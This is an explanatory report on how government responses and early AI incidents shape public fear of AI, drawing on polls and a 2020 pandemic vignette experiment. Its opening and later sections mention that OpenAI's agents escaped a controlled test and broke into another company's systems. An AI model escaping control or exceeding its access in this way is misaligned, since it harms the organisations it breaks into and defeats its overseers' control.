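# How government responses and early incidents affect public fear of AI

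## What fear of AI is and how it is measured

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is the emotion people feel when they see AI as a threat to them. Researchers have surveyed the public about AI since at least 2014, mostly through opinion polls, and the subject became more important in 2026. That summer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. After an incident like this, in which an AI system causes harm or acts without authorisation and the public hears of it, a government has to decide how to respond. This report is about whether that response changes how afraid people are.

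No published experiment appears to have directly tested how government responses and early incidents affect public fear of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Polls and experiments on AI answer part of the question. The rest has to be inferred from epidemics, accidents and other hazards, which is weaker evidence. A more basic problem is that most of the polls newspapers describe as measuring fear of AI measure something else.

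### Fear, concern, likelihood and policy support

Psychologists usually define fear as a basic, intense emotion that arises when someone detects an imminent threat. A person can believe that AI is dangerous without feeling this emotion, which requires the threat to seem close. For example, someone who thinks AI might well end humanity in fifty years, but feels calm about it, holds a belief about risk rather than a fear. Researchers who study fear during epidemics try to measure the emotion itself by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel worried, fearful, or frightened".

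Pollsters rarely ask people how they feel about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) sorted the questions in 189 studies of public opinion on AI and found that 88% dealt with what people know or judge, 7% with what they do, and only 4% with what they feel. The collection stops at 2023, so the mix may have shifted since. Some pollsters do give people a list of feelings to choose from. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys whose lists included "nervous", "hopeful", "excited" and "cautious".

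Most AI polls measure concern, a stated judgement that something is worrying or risky. Concern is hard to separate from fear. Someone who says "I'm concerned" may feel afraid or may be giving a considered opinion, and the pollster can't tell which. The distinction still matters because four of the most quoted poll questions on AI differ in how closely they relate to fear, and an incident could change the answers to one but not the others.

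*American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey by the US research organisation Pew Research Center, has the question that comes closest to asking about a feeling. It asks how the growing presence of AI in daily life "makes you feel", and people can answer "more concerned than excited", the reverse, or "equally concerned and excited". These answers compare concern with excitement and don't measure how strong either one is. Someone whose excitement fades while their concern stays the same moves from "equally" to "more concerned". Someone who was already more concerned than excited, and is now badly frightened, gives the same answer as before. The share answering "more concerned" can therefore rise without anyone becoming more afraid, or stay the same even though many people have.

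In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos asked people whether AI is good or bad for society, and then whether it is good or bad for them personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results. These questions measure how people judge AI's effects. People can think AI is bad for society because of jobs or inequality without feeling personally in danger, and their answers to the two questions may differ. Dreksler and colleagues note a similar, consistent pattern on employment, where people worry more about jobs in general than about their own.

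The Associated Press and its polling partner NORC asked people whether AI was developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. The question is about pace, and a person can think AI is developing too fast without being afraid of it.

"High risk of human extinction" concerns perceived likelihood, or how probable someone thinks an outcome is. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, people rated it alongside other possible consequences, such as hacking and job losses. Other pollsters have asked about extinction in ways that seem similar but differ. For Politico, the research firm Public First used a scale that included "almost certainly", a "significant" risk and a "moderate" risk, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents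 picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. This ranks AI against other threats, so its share could fall simply because a war had broken out.

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without seeming to fear it much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters in which a quarter thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not name it among their top two issues. "Don't care" is probably too strong, since people may rank issues by what they think politicians can do something about. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with widespread, intense fear of AI.

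Policy support, meaning whether people want a rule, a pause or a ban, is also separate from fear. People can favour safety standards for AI without fearing it, much as most people favour them for lifts. They can also fear AI but oppose a new law because they distrust those who would enforce it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one question on how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another on whether they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities had also asked separate questions about worry, extinction within 10 and within 50 years, a pause in research, and regulation. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) measures trust with a separate question on how much confidence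 people have in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

News reports tend to treat all of these as the same thing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity. On the scale that The Blaze describes, the total reaches a majority only if it includes people who chose "moderate risk", and "terrified" seems too strong a word for them. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) uses "fear" in its headline and "worry" in its text for the same answer about job loss. Even Quinnipiac's release quotes a professor at the university who sees a theme of "the fear of harm coming from AI" in the answers, although the survival question asked about concern.

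### Incident, response, outcome

Explaining how events change fear requires specifying which event, so it helps to separate three stages. The first is the incident, whose severity depends on how much damage it did and how quickly the trouble is spreading. The second is the government response, which varies in type (nothing, a statement, a voluntary agreement with companies, a binding rule or a shutdown) and in speed, meaning how long the government takes to act. The third is the policy outcome, meaning whether the hazard visibly shrinks, stays the same or grows after the response.

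Political scientists have used this division for epidemics, where it works well because health authorities publish case counts and people can see whether cases are falling. It fits AI less well because outcomes are harder to identify. After a White House meeting in September 2026, President Trump said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, in the words of The Pulse of NH. The type and date of that response are clear, but its outcome is much harder to establish. If companies disclose fewer break-ins by their agents over the following year, the agents may be safer, or the companies may be disclosing less of what happens. An increase in disclosures may be due to better detection. A finding that people respond strongly to policy outcomes in an epidemic therefore applies to AI only to the extent that people can see an outcome.

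### What each research design can show

Random assignment is the cleanest way to test whether one thing causes another. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short scenario, and a computer randomly chooses some of its details. For example, the scenario might describe an AI system that disables hospital computers. The computer would choose whether the failure hit one hospital or a hundred, whether the government waited ten days or sixty to respond, and whether further failures then became rarer or more common. Participants then rate how much they agree with the statement "I feel worried, fearful, or frightened".

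Since chance decided who read which version, the people who read "ten days" will on average resemble those who read "sixty days" in age, party and temperament. If 40% of the first group and 46% of the second agree with the statement (these figures are invented), the estimated treatment effect of the slower response is six percentage points, though chance differences between the groups could make the true effect larger or smaller. The computer picked each detail independently, so the researchers can also estimate the effect of speed separately from the effect of severity. This is seldom possible with real events, because governments tend to act sooner and harder when the damage is worse. A quick response and a frightened public will therefore often occur together even if the response frightened nobody.

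The weakness of these experiments is that participants only read a paragraph about an imaginary event. Minutes later, they report what they feel or suppose they would feel, without having heard how neighbours, television or party leaders interpret it. People who took part in a pandemic experiment in 2020 knew what a pandemic was like, but hardly anyone has comparable experience of a serious AI accident.

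A before-and-after comparison uses survey answers collected before and after a real event, sometimes because the event happened to fall in the middle of a survey. Any fear it finds is real, but the cause is hard to identify. For example, Reuters and Ipsos completed a poll on 20 September 2026. Earlier that month, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had publicly quit over the possibility that AI might wipe out humanity, and major AI companies had been calling for a slowdown. These events followed the summer's hacking disclosures. If answers had changed since August, it would be hard to tell which of these was responsible. Researchers usually address this problem with a comparison group that the event did not reach, such as people in a distant region, but such a group is hard to find because AI news reaches nearly everyone at once.

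In a tracking poll, a pollster asks new samples the same question at regular intervals. The earlier results help show whether a rise in fear after an incident departs from the existing trend or continues it. Pew has asked its excited-or-concerned question about once a year since 2021, often enough to show that opinion shifted between two summers but not that it shifted in the week after a break-in. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from two waves, one in February and March and one in June and July. Dreksler and colleagues could find no long-running, comprehensive tracker of AI attitudes in the United States as of early 2025; the most detailed one they knew of was German and surveyed a thousand people a month between 2020 and 2024. Trackers also hide opposing changes that cancel out. If a government announcement calms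 a tenth of the public and alarms another tenth, the overall figure stays the same.

In a focus group, a moderator lets perhaps eight people talk about a topic such as a rogue AI agent. The group is too small to show what share of the country is afraid, but it can reveal what people think of when they hear "AI risk", such as their children's homework or a film. Knowing this helps researchers interpret survey percentages.

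### Margins of error, and why figures from two pollsters do not subtract

A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages: from 36% to 39% is three points (and also, confusingly, an increase of about 8%). Whether three points mean anything depends first on sampling error, the luck involved in questioning a few thousand people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

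1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* at one half and *n* at 1,000, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 points. If the pollster could repeat the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.1 points of the figure for the whole population. Halving the margin requires surveying four times as many people. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which widens the margin somewhat. For the 3,488 adults in Pew's survey of June 2026, the formula gives 1.7 points, and Pew states 1.8.

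A change between two polls includes the sampling error of both, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times that of either poll. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 had 1,277 respondents, and a change between two polls of that size has to reach nearly four points before one can be fairly sure that it is more than chance. Differences between parties are harder to detect. About 28% of the adults in Pew's February survey called themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats. In a poll of 1,277, that makes some 350 people in each party, with a margin of about five points for each group. To show that an incident moved Republicans more than it moved Democrats, one must compare the changes in the two groups, and the margin on that comparison is around ten points. An ordinary pair of polls would therefore miss all but a very large partisan difference in how people react.

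All of this assumes the same question, put in the same way to the same kind of sample, and usually none of these stays the same when the pollster changes. Ipsos (2026) writes in its methods note, "Sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls." Some pollsters sample all adults, while Jain's poll and the one Balara (2026) reported for Fox News in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* covered only registered voters. Some draw probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, while others take volunteers from the internet. Of 112 AI studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Wording also varies within a single firm. In May 2026 YouGov asked whether AI was moving "too fast" and about three weeks later whether it was advancing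 "too quickly", and YouGov (2026) describes these as similar questions.

Comparing polls that offer different answer options can mislead, as questions about the pace of AI show. In February 2026, Pew found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing "too quickly". In October, after a summer of incidents, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was advancing "too fast". But Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure is 75% and AP-NORC's is 65%. The apparent one-point rise then becomes a ten-point fall, and neither measures a change in opinion.

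## Why a government response could calm people or alarm them

A government that acts after an AI incident may make the technology safer, but it also shows people that officials think the technology is dangerous. People should become calmer if they mainly notice the protection and more afraid if they mainly notice the warning. Several theories are relevant to which effect is stronger, though researchers built most of them to explain something other than fear, such as votes or support for public spending. The theories also differ on whether the severity of the incident or the speed, type or outcome of the response matters most.

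### Action as restored control

The simplest reason to expect a government response to calm people is that they find it frightening to have no control over a threat, and a government can take control on their behalf. Suppose an AI agent has disabled the computers at a local hospital. A patient there can't stop the agent, but if the government orders it shut down, the patient knows that somebody is in charge. If this account is right, a fast and forceful response should calm people most, and a long official silence should leave them frightened.

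Some psychological evidence supports the idea that people rely on governments in this way. *God and the Government* reports three experiments in which people whose sense of personal control had fallen became more inclined to defend external systems. The paper gives this as part of the reason governments and religions often have so much support.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiments concern support for institutions rather than fear. Someone may support the government because she is frightened, and remain frightened. An announcement also only promises control. If AI agents are still breaking into hospitals a month after the government's order, people who relied on that promise may feel worse than if nobody had made one. So even if people are calmed by a sense that the government is in control, the outcome should matter, perhaps more than the choice of measure.

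### Action as a warning

A risk signal is what people infer from an event or announcement about how dangerous a hazard is, beyond the harm done. The concept comes from research on how the public perceives risk, including Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why accidents that experts consider minor can alarm a whole country. It compares a train wreck with a mishap at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. A wreck that kills many people may disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains and learn nothing new from it. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the system, and that worse may follow.

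Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought it unlikely that anyone would die from the radioactivity released, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. AI agents are at least as unfamiliar as reactors were then. On this view, the public's reaction should depend less on how many computers OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 than on what the break-in suggests about whether companies can control their agents.

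"Amplification" is a term from communications theory. Each person or organisation that passes on a message strengthens some parts of it and weakens others, so the next recipient gets a different message. Kasperson and colleagues call these people and organisations "stations", and they include public agencies, scientists, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. They suggest that information amplifies a risk when there is a lot of it, experts dispute it, it is dramatic, or it calls up powerful images. An emergency announcement could easily meet all four conditions. It brings more news coverage, and opponents find experts to contest it. Reassuring claims in that coverage may not undo the effect. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

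The same process can also make a risk seem smaller to the public. Smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt are serious hazards that aroused relatively little public interest, according to Kasperson and colleagues. A government that says nothing about a hazard may help keep it obscure.

Official reassurance can backfire too. Kasperson and colleagues list events that might send strong signals, including a regulator's statement that a contaminant in the water supply poses only a very low risk compared with other risks. People may conclude that the managers don't care about those who will be harmed. The list also includes officials resigning for reasons of conscience, which suggests that managers are hiding something. The Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 over the danger of AI could have sent a similar signal. These readings are plausible, but the paper sets out a framework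 and doesn't test them.

One of its cases does involve government action. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. Worldwide consumption of the cheese, including that made by French rivals, then fell by more than 25%. The recall removed a danger, but people also bought less of the cheese that had not been recalled. This fits the risk signal account, although news of the bacteria might have reduced sales as much without a recall.

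A later study, *Social amplification of risk*, examined how physical harm, media coverage and public perceptions produced the social and economic effects of 128 hazard events. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped those effects and depended systematically on the characteristics of the hazard and the event, so public alarm isn't arbitrary. The study does not settle whether a government's announcement adds to that alarm.

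### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show when the warning in an announcement outweighs the protection. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a newly reported AI hazard is serious. She believes that her government would announce emergency measures with probability 0.8 if the hazard were serious, and with probability 0.2 if it were not, since governments sometimes overreact. In 100 such situations, the hazard would be serious in 20, and the government would act in 16 of them. It would also act in 16 of the 80 situations where the hazard was not serious. Half of all announcements would therefore concern a serious hazard, so on hearing one she should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

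(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The measures should also reduce the damage if the hazard turns out to be serious. If that damage would be 1 without the measures, her expected harm before the announcement was 0.2. If the measures cut the damage by a share *c*, her expected harm afterwards is 0.5 × (1 − *c*). So if she thinks the measures will cut the damage by less than 60%, she will expect more harm after the announcement than before it, even though the measures help.

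Now suppose a severe incident has already happened and she starts at 70%. The same announcement raises her estimate only to about 90%, because she was already fairly sure. The measures now need to cut harm by only 22.5% for her to expect less harm than she did before the announcement.

The general formula for this break-even cut is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*/*a*),

where *p* is her initial estimate, *a* is the probability that the government acts if the hazard is serious, and *b* is the probability that it acts if the hazard is not. The higher *p* is, the less the measures have to achieve. If she expects them to cut harm by 40%, the announcement increases her expected harm by half when she starts at 20%, and reduces it by almost a quarter when she starts at 70%. The prediction is that the same measure will alarm people more when the hazard is doubtful and calm them more when it is already evident.

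The formula also suggests that routine responses should alarm people less than extraordinary ones. If the law required a safety inspection after every AI incident, *a* and *b* would be equal, and she would learn nothing about the danger from the announcement of an inspection. Political pressure could have a similar effect. After a frightening incident, a government may feel obliged to act even if the hazard is not serious, which raises *b* and makes its response weaker evidence of danger.

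Inaction is also evidence, and the same rule lowers her estimate from 20% to about 6%, or from 70% to about 37%, if the government does nothing. To leave her as calm as inaction would, the measures therefore have to cut harm by much more, by 88% if she starts at 20% and by 59% if she starts at 70%. Many vignette experiments compare people who read that the government acted with people who read that it did not. Action could look alarming in such an experiment even if people would feel safer after an announcement than before it.

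Few people would probably feel reassured by a government that did nothing after a hospital failure. The calculation implies that they would because it assumes that officials know more than the public and act on what they know. Someone who distrusts the government may think it acts for publicity or stays silent to protect companies. She then learns little about the hazard from its announcements, and its conduct may itself frighten her. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about public meetings on a hazard. Readers rated the risk higher when the stories described distrust and controversy, even though the stories gave the same information about the risk.

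Fear also doesn't follow probability closely, because a vivid story can make a threat seem near without changing anyone's estimate of the odds. During the Three Mile Island accident, a report said that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days. Kasperson and colleagues have no doubt that the report increased fear near the plant and around the world. Someone who had read it might well have stayed frightened after learning that an explosion was unlikely. The woman in the example also makes up her mind alone, whereas real people hear what neighbours and party leaders think. The calculation is therefore best used to predict the direction of an effect, not its size.

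### Attention and the demand for action

An incident can also change what people pay attention to. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden disasters that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often lead them to press for solutions. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition only partly, because the company disclosed it days afterwards, and OpenAI said even later that its own agents were probably responsible.

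How people will use this attention is harder to predict. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland argues that interest groups may mobilise after such an event and often try either to expand the issue or to contain it. Groups that want new rules present the event as a policy failure, while their opponents try to slow the debate until the costs of acting become clear. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland is less confident that events teach people about the "real" problem. He argues that large events become symbols, which each side can interpret to suit itself. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident revived debates about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, but people in different countries drew different conclusions from it. An event may also fail to change policy.

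These ideas suggest that speed could matter for a reason unrelated to reassurance, since attention fades and a slow government may no longer face pressure to act. A government response might also prolong attention to the incident by giving both sides something to fight over. None of this is a theory of fear, though, and whether more attention means more fear would depend on what people heard.

Policy can feed back into opinion in another way. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public resembles a thermostat that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. The demand for more policy, *R*, is the gap between the level of policy that people prefer, *P\**, and the level they have, *P*:

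*R* = *P\** − *P*.

Demand can therefore rise because people want more or because the government does less. If the government does more while preferences stay the same, demand falls.

Wlezien tested this on American attitudes to spending, using a survey question that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little". When the government increased defence appropriations, net support for still more defence spending fell, and he found the same pattern across a set of five social programmes. The level of spending people preferred also changed over time. For defence, he tracked it using public dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough measure of the threat Americans perceived.

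A serious AI incident might affect opinion much as a growing Soviet threat did. For example, on a scale of AI regulation from 0 to 10, the current level might be 3 and the typical person might want 5, so the demand for more regulation is the gap of 2. If an incident raises the preferred level to 8, demand rises to 5. If the government then passes a law that takes regulation to 7, demand falls to 1. People may be as afraid as they were before the law, but think that the government has now done most of what it should. A poll would still show a steep drop in support for more rules, and a newspaper might report that the public had calmed down. If the law also makes people think the danger is greater than they had believed, the preferred level rises to 9 and demand falls only to 2, so support for more rules falls even though fear has increased.

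The thermostatic effect also depends on people noticing what the government has done. Wlezien expects it where policy is clear and people care about the subject. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (Pacheco, 2013) found that demand for more state spending on education or welfare fell as spending increased, but that this response depended on how salient the issue was. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka are more optimistic, finding that news coverage gives a good indication of where policy is heading and that the public as a whole responds, including people who know little about politics.

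A budget is easier to follow than a voluntary agreement between a president and AI companies, so people may be less likely to respond to AI policy in this way. The thermostatic model may also not fit AI if the parties don't differ much on it. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* applies the model only to partisan issues. On other issues, people don't expect policy to change when a different party takes power, so they have nothing to react against.

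### Judging actions and judging results

People may also respond to how well the government has done. In *Make It Rain?*, Gasper and Reeves compared two ways voters might judge politicians after severe weather. A "responsive" electorate punishes them for the damage regardless of what they did about it, while an "attentive" electorate judges their actions. Using county results from American elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006, they found that voters punished presidents and governors for weather damage, but that official actions had much larger effects. When a governor asked for federal disaster aid and the president refused, the governor gained votes even though no aid had arrived, and the president lost votes.

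Political scientists who study fear in epidemics have since adapted this idea to say that people focus mainly on results, so effort counts for little unless the hazard shrinks. Few people know enough about a disease to say whether a lockdown was the right measure or whether thirty days was too long to wait, but almost anyone can understand that cases are falling. This differs substantially from the original argument by Gasper and Reeves that voters reward effort even when it achieves nothing.

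There are good reasons to expect fear to work differently from voting. Voters have to decide whom to blame, and Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues argue in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections* that partisanship affects that decision. Frightened people want to know whether the danger is still there, which doesn't require blaming anyone. They can judge that more directly from the result of the government's response than from the effort it made.

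The outcomes of AI rules are often hard to see, which makes successful prevention especially easy to miss, since an accident that never happens gives people nothing to notice. Gasper and Reeves cite a study by Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra in which voters did not reward politicians for spending that prevented disaster losses. If people judge by results, a rule that prevents AI accidents might do little to calm them, and a single later break-in could undo whatever reassurance it had provided.

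The table shows what each account predicts. The entries for focusing events and the thermostatic model cover attention and demand for policy because neither account directly predicts fear.

| Account | More severe incident | Faster response | Stronger measure | Hazard shrinks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored control | More fear | Less fear | Less fear | Less fear |
| Risk signal | More fear, but a later response alarms less | More fear if speed suggests urgency | More fear if the hazard was doubtful | Less fear |
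| Social amplification | Matters less than how unfamiliar the hazard is | Depends on coverage and trust | More fear if it adds drama or dispute | Fear may be slow to fall |
| Focusing events | More attention | Action comes before attention fades | More for interest groups to contest | No clear prediction |
| Thermostatic model | More demand for action | Demand falls sooner | Demand falls further | Demand falls if people feel less threatened |
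| Attentive electorate, judging by results | Small increase in fear | Little effect | Little effect | Much less fear |

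## The 2020 pandemic experiment on severity, speed and results

*Can Policy Responses to Pandemics Reduce Mass Fear?* (Bechtel, O'Brochta and Tavits, 2022) reports an experiment that bears on several of these predictions. In June 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, the experiment asked 5,461 American adults to imagine an outbreak of a deadly disease. It randomly varied how severe the outbreak was, how long the state government waited to act, what the government did, and whether cases then fell. There is no equivalent experiment on AI, so this is the closest guide available.

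People's fear depended mostly on whether cases later fell. It depended somewhat on the severity of the outbreak and little on the government's speed or choice of measure. The evidence for the effect of falling cases is strong, but the results on speed and party differences are less certain because the experiment measured them less well.

### What participants read

Each scenario contained five details, and each detail had three versions.

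| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| How fast the disease is spreading | Very slowly; at a moderate rate; very quickly |
| People infected so far in the United States | 10,000; 100,000; 1,000,000 |
| How long the state government has watched without acting | 10 days; 30 days; 60 days |
| What it then decides to do | Nothing; a distancing order that bans large gatherings but leaves businesses and schools open; a stay-at-home order that leaves only essential businesses open |
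| New cases two weeks later | Decreased a lot; remained the same; increased a lot |

A computer randomly picked one version of each detail in a scenario. One participant might have read about a disease that had infected 10,000 people and was spreading very quickly, a government that waited 60 days before ordering everyone to stay at home, and a large fall in new cases afterwards. Each participant rated four scenarios in a row, which gave 21,844 ratings. If every version was equally likely, each appeared in about 7,300 ratings.

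Random selection also produced some odd scenarios, which affect what the results mean. In about a third of all scenarios, the state government watched the outbreak for 10, 30 or 60 days and then decided to do nothing. In about a ninth, it did nothing and cases fell a lot anyway.

### How the researchers measured fear

After each scenario, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

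- "I feel worried, fearful, or frightened."
- "I have thoughts of losing control or bad things happening."
- "I am afraid that the situation could worsen."
- "I feel the need to stock up on essential products (for example, food)."

The first two statements come from a very short questionnaire for detecting panic disorder. The third is about the future, and the fourth is about behaviour, since people in 2020 had been emptying supermarket shelves. Answers to all four were closely correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.78, even though a person might stock up out of prudence rather than fear. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, was 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Some of this consistency may come from people ticking similar boxes for similar statements.

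Bechtel and colleagues averaged each participant's four answers, scored from 1 to 5, and counted a participant as afraid if the average was above 3, the midpoint. Someone who somewhat agreed with one statement and was neutral on the rest would average 3.25 and count as afraid, as would someone who strongly agreed with all four. The index therefore measures how many people lean towards fear rather than how intense their fear is, and it would not change if terrified people became mildly uneasy. They found much the same pattern with the raw scores, so the cutoff is probably not responsible for their results.

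### Falling cases reduced fear most

When new cases fell a lot, the share of participants who counted as afraid was 30 to 35 percentage points lower, though the article's wording leaves some doubt about the comparison. Bechtel and colleagues write that a stable infection rate reduced fear substantially and that a falling rate "further" reduced it by 30 to 35 points, which could mean a drop from the stable scenarios. But their statistical model compares each version of a detail with a single baseline, so the figure is more likely to be the whole gap between scenarios where cases rose a lot and scenarios where they fell a lot.

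Severity had a much smaller effect than the outcome. Each of the four measures of fear was about 2 to 8 points higher when the disease was spreading very quickly than when it was spreading very slowly. The number of people infected had a similar effect, so even a hundredfold increase changed fear by at most about a quarter as much as the outcome did.

This difference may be partly because participants learned both the severity and the outcome before saying how they felt. Once people know that cases have fallen a lot in the past two weeks, the earlier rate of spread is out of date. In a real emergency, people learn how bad things are well before they learn whether the response worked, and the experiment did not measure fear during that wait. Asking participants how they felt after the first two sentences might well have shown a larger effect of severity. This gap matters for AI because months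 could pass after an incident before anyone can tell whether the danger has shrunk.

The type of measure had little or no systematic effect on fear, except that stricter measures made people more inclined to stock up on supplies. The stay-at-home order may have alarmed them, but people who expect to be stuck at home also have a practical reason to buy food.

Bechtel and colleagues explain the pattern with the modified attentive electorate account described earlier, in which people rely on results because they know too little to judge the measures.

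Participants may also have had nothing left to learn from the government's choice to issue a stay-at-home order. They were living through a pandemic, and they had just read that the disease was potentially deadly and how many people had caught it. The earlier calculation about risk signals predicted that drastic action would alarm people most when they doubted that the hazard was serious. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a drastic measure would be equally neutral for a hazard like frontier AI, where many people are still unsure how dangerous it is.

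### How much speed mattered

Bechtel and colleagues describe the speed result with different emphasis across their article. In the results section they report that faster action "significantly reduces fear", but in the abstract they write that speed affected fear "minimally", and in the conclusion that it was "largely inconsequential". Bechtel, O'Brochta and Tavits had already used "minimally" in an early version of the study, *The Effect of Policy Responses to Infectious Disease on Feelings of Fear* (2020).

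Other people close to the project also describe the result differently. Singh and Weiss, two of the project's research assistants, write in their post *Pandemic Panic* that swift measures are crucial and reduce fear. ECONtribute, Bechtel's research centre at the University of Cologne, says in its press release *Mass Fear Decreases When Measures to Contain Pandemics are Effective* (2022) that the speed and type of measure hardly influence fear.

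These statements mostly fit together, because a statistically significant effect can be very small. It only has to be larger than chance would usually produce, and in a sample this big chance produces very little. With about 7,281 ratings for each version of a detail, the standard error of the difference between two versions (the typical size of its random error) is at most about

√(0.25/7,281 + 0.25/7,281) ≈ 0.0083,

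or 0.83 points. Any difference above roughly 1.6 points, which is 1.96 times the standard error, would therefore count as significant.

The article's text gives no number for the effect of speed, but we can estimate a rough range. The effect was significant, so it was probably at least 1.6 points, and it ranked below the effect of severity, which was between 2 and 8 points. Acting after 10 days rather than 60 therefore probably reduced the share of frightened people by a few points, about a tenth of the reduction from falling cases.

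This average may understate how much speed matters when a government acts. In a third of the scenarios the government decided to do nothing, and reaching that decision after 10 days rather than 60 probably didn't make people calmer. If speed made no difference in those scenarios, an average effect of 3 points would mean an effect of 4.5 points in the others. Even that is too small to call "crucial", as Singh and Weiss do.

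### Measures still matter through their results

In the experiment, the computer chose the outcome without regard to the government's measure, so cases were as likely to fall after the government did nothing as after a stay-at-home order. The small effects of speed and type therefore don't include the effects of anything the action achieves. In a real epidemic, a government's measures help determine whether cases fall, so the experiment doesn't show that what a government does is unimportant.

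Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stay-at-home order makes cases fall instead of rise in 30 of every 100 outbreaks. If falling cases reduce fear by 32 points, the order would reduce fear by almost 10 points on average (0.3 × 32), even if people were indifferent to the order itself. The same applies to speed if acting early makes success more likely.

Bechtel and colleagues write that effective government policy reduces fear, which is slightly more than their experiment shows. They randomly varied whether cases fell, but not whether the government caused the fall. The average effect of falling cases therefore includes participants who read that the government did nothing and cases fell anyway. When the researchers checked whether the effects depended on which measure the government took, whether cases fell still mattered far more than how severe the outbreak was. The simplest interpretation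 is that people feel safer when a danger recedes, whatever the cause. If so, a government can calm people about AI by visibly reducing the danger, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that announcing a measure would calm them much by itself.

### Approval responded to effort as well

Participants also rated the statement "The state government is handling the situation well." A successful outcome raised agreement by 26 points, again the largest effect. Approval was also quite sensitive to how severe the outbreak was and how quickly and strictly the government acted. Members of every party generally preferred stricter measures, but Democrats' preference was considerably stronger.

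Participants evidently read the sentence about the government's response, since it changed their opinion of the government. This helps rule out skimming as the reason the sentence didn't make them feel much safer. The approval answers fit Gasper and Reeves's finding that voters reward effort, while the fear answers support the idea that fear depends on results.

Results also affect how people in other countries judge their governments. *Government Performance and Democracy*, a preregistered survey experiment with 22,500 people in 12 countries during the pandemic, found that people use information about both health and the economy when they evaluate their government. After an AI incident, then, a rise in a president's approval would be poor evidence that the public had become less afraid, since quick action might win approval without reducing fear much.

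### Democrats and Republicans

Bechtel and colleagues found "strikingly similar" effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also found no profound differences between viewers of Fox News or One America News Network, two right-wing channels, and everyone else. The researchers had good reason to expect a partisan difference, because Republicans were more sceptical that the virus was severe and tended to dislike government intervention. Their fear might therefore have depended less on the outbreak's severity or the government's response.

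One difference between Democrats and Republicans was statistically significant. Fear fell more among Republicans when cases stayed the same rather than rising. This may well be due to chance, because five details with three versions each allow ten comparisons with a baseline. If the parties didn't differ at all, the chance of at least one false positive in ten independent tests would be about 40%.

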